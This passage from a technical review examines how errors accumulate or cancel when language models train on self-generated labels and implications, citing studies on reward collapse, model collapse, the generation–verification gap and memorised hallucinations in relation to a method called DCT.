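$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous version. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real training step covers only part of that distance, but the direction is the same, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is right.

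He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its confidence. In 22 cases, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. However, after training on any one of six problems where the model mostly rewarded a wrong answer, it could solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

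### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

That last result would be surprising if training on wrong labels simply taught the model wrong answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Each training step combines the updates from many problems. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their updates largely cancel, while the updates from correct labels add up.

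For random errors this is easy to calculate. If $G$ is the update from correct labels and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the individual rewards is flipped at random, the expected update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G.$$

When 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, the update shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule that favoured certain response lengths on every problem, the update lost its direction, so the pattern of the errors mattered much more than their number.

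Errors from majority votes behaved like random errors. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the updates from correct answers to different problems were 30 to 60 times as closely aligned with one another as the errors were. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate.

Both exceptions are worrying for DCT. An isolated mistake about oranges and apples might cancel out, but a habit of guessing birthplaces from sports would shift the model in the same direction for every athlete. A false seed whose implications all support it is also a small misconception. In most of the fact-checking runs, DCT also trains on the same statements about 30 times, in batches of only four. In the mathematics experiments, where batches were much larger, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1%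 of the change in the model's answer to it. With batches of four, a false statement has far more influence on what the model learns about that statement's subject.

Shared tendencies can also explain why the amount of data affects collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from the finding of He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In Ding's simplified model, the preference for one of two answers to problem $i$ is

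$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a bias shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training, so individual preferences firm up slowly. The shared bias gets a signal from every problem, and its growth rate doesn't fall as $N$ rises. More problems therefore give a small random bias more time to grow before the individual answers are settled. Above a critical number, every problem ends up with the same answer.

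The critical number is lower when the model starts out less confident. In the simplified model, preferences that start out confident enough never collapse. Ding also tested the idea by training a small transformer without labels. The collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction and came back when Ding restored it.

The obvious shared bias in DCT would be the tendency to call claims false, which grew during one round on CREAK. A second round with the same judge could strengthen it further. Ding's theory concerns reinforcement learning, and nobody has tested it on DCT.

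### Does model collapse apply?

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported a related problem, which they called *model collapse*, in which models deteriorate when each generation trains on text written by the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded that models degrade if generated text replaces the original human text, but can avoid collapse if it accumulates alongside the human text.

Later work put more weight on checking. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse and studies whether a model can verify its own output. Ding considers the collapse that occurs when a model generates its own rewards to be related to model collapse but distinct, because it happens within one training run. Shafayat and colleagues leave open how far the older findings apply to reinforcement learning. DCT fine-tunes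 directly on generated text, so in that respect it is closer to the older work than to reinforcement learning.

Trusted seeds make DCT quite different from the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied, because each round brings in text from outside the model and every implication is only one step away from that text. In the earlier illustration, 82% of the statements produced in a third round would still be valid if the seeds were trusted, but this could fall to 55% if the round built on the model's own conclusions. Keeping the earlier seeds in the training data would follow the advice to accumulate data rather than replace it.

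Mistakes can still accumulate with trusted seeds, because the updated model supplies the background knowledge for correlative implications and carries out the double-check. If it wrongly learned in the first round that pesäpallo comes from Sweden, it can combine that error with a correct seed in the second. Using the original model to generate and check implications in every round would prevent this, but those steps would lose whatever the updates taught the model. When the model also writes its own seeds, no outside information enters the process, and the older warnings apply much more strongly.

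### Is checking easier than generating?

The usual reply to these worries is that a model can recognise errors that it can't avoid making. Song and colleagues measure this with the *generation–verification gap*. For a model $f$, let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of all its answers and $J(f_{\mathrm{kept}})$ the accuracy of those that remain after it has filtered them itself. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f_{\mathrm{kept}}) - J(f).$$

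A positive gap means training on the remaining answers could improve the model. By the same measure, DCT's double-check has a gap of about eight points, which may be due to chance.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. They tested Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its own answers raised that by at most 0.3 percentage points. The gap was below one point for every model size and sometimes slightly negative, probably because a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it.

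Mathematics offers more room for checking, but small models didn't benefit. Llama-2-7B, the model that Akyürek and colleagues used for DCT, had a positive gap with almost none of the checking methods. Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is in principle easier to check than to solve, but even on small 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models gained anything. Their gains were large. Qwen-2-72B solved 9% of the puzzles, while 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were correct.

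When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models had generated and filtered themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many attempts, perhaps because they had filtered out rare correct answers.

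The double-check differs from both trivia questions and mathematics problems. A model can sometimes judge from the wording alone whether one statement follows from another, but when the answer depends on background knowledge, the task is closer to trivia. The results from Natural Questions therefore don't rule out a useful double-check, but they give little reason to trust one from a model like Llama-2-7B. Larger models may well do better.

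Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a more favourable picture of models' ability to check facts. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models from four families and tested them throughout training. All the models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. A model can therefore be better at checking a fact than at producing it when it has half learned or half forgotten the fact, but this gap tends to close once it knows the fact well.

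The same pattern appears in newer models. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right result about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. This is an easier test than the one Song and colleagues used. The researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas in DCT the model judges its own mistakes, which it is more likely to accept.

Updates are a particular weakness. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. The training data hadn't included a statement that the old answer was now wrong. DCT also leaves this out when a developer inserts an edit, because it then trains only on the seed and its implications. If the edited model judged a second round of generated statements, it could accept consequences of both the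 old fact and the new one. Training on contradictions labeled "false", as DCT already does for fact-checking, might help, but Akyürek and colleagues didn't test this for edits.

### What becomes of a false statement after training

No published experiment seems to have followed a model's own false implications through training to see whether they lead to further false statements, so the rate at which mistakes spread in DCT is unknown. To measure it, people would have to label the implications as true or false before training, then have the updated model generate new ones and count how many of the new errors depend on the old ones.

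There is evidence for the first step, in which the model memorises its own error. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that training for better reasoning raised models' recall of the false statements it had reinforced by 4.83% on average. The effect was strongest for false statements about the hardest questions, and it occurred even when the model later retracted the statement in the same answer. Afterwards, the model was also less likely to abstain from repeating it. Training on a discussion that reaches the right verdict may therefore still teach the model the errors made along the way. DCT avoids that particular risk because it discards the discussion in the double-check and trains only on the accepted statements.

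Fine-tuning can also produce errors even when the training text is true. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that learning new facts can make a model hallucinate about facts it learned in pretraining, mainly because similar facts interfere with one another. A form of self-distillation that limits how far the model's outputs drift during training reduced these hallucinations. Implications of a seed are usually about the same few people and places, so this interference could cause errors in DCT even if the double-check were perfect.

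The closest test of whether a memorised error spreads uses falsehoods that researchers supplied. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the true versions. After 1,000 statements for each capital, the models preferred the false capital on 96% to 100% of direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models in a game where a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four cities on the board.

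The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with truthfully trained models. The models had learned the false statement almost completely, but it affected related answers much less. Total accuracy in the game fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led to a third city. Training on the true statements afterwards restored the direct answers but not all of the decisions.

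This limited spread fits the weakness DCT is meant to overcome, since a model that misses the consequences of true facts will also miss those of false ones. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore happens to keep some errors from spreading. DCT removes part of that protection if a false statement becomes a seed in a later round, because the model then writes implications with that statement in its prompt.
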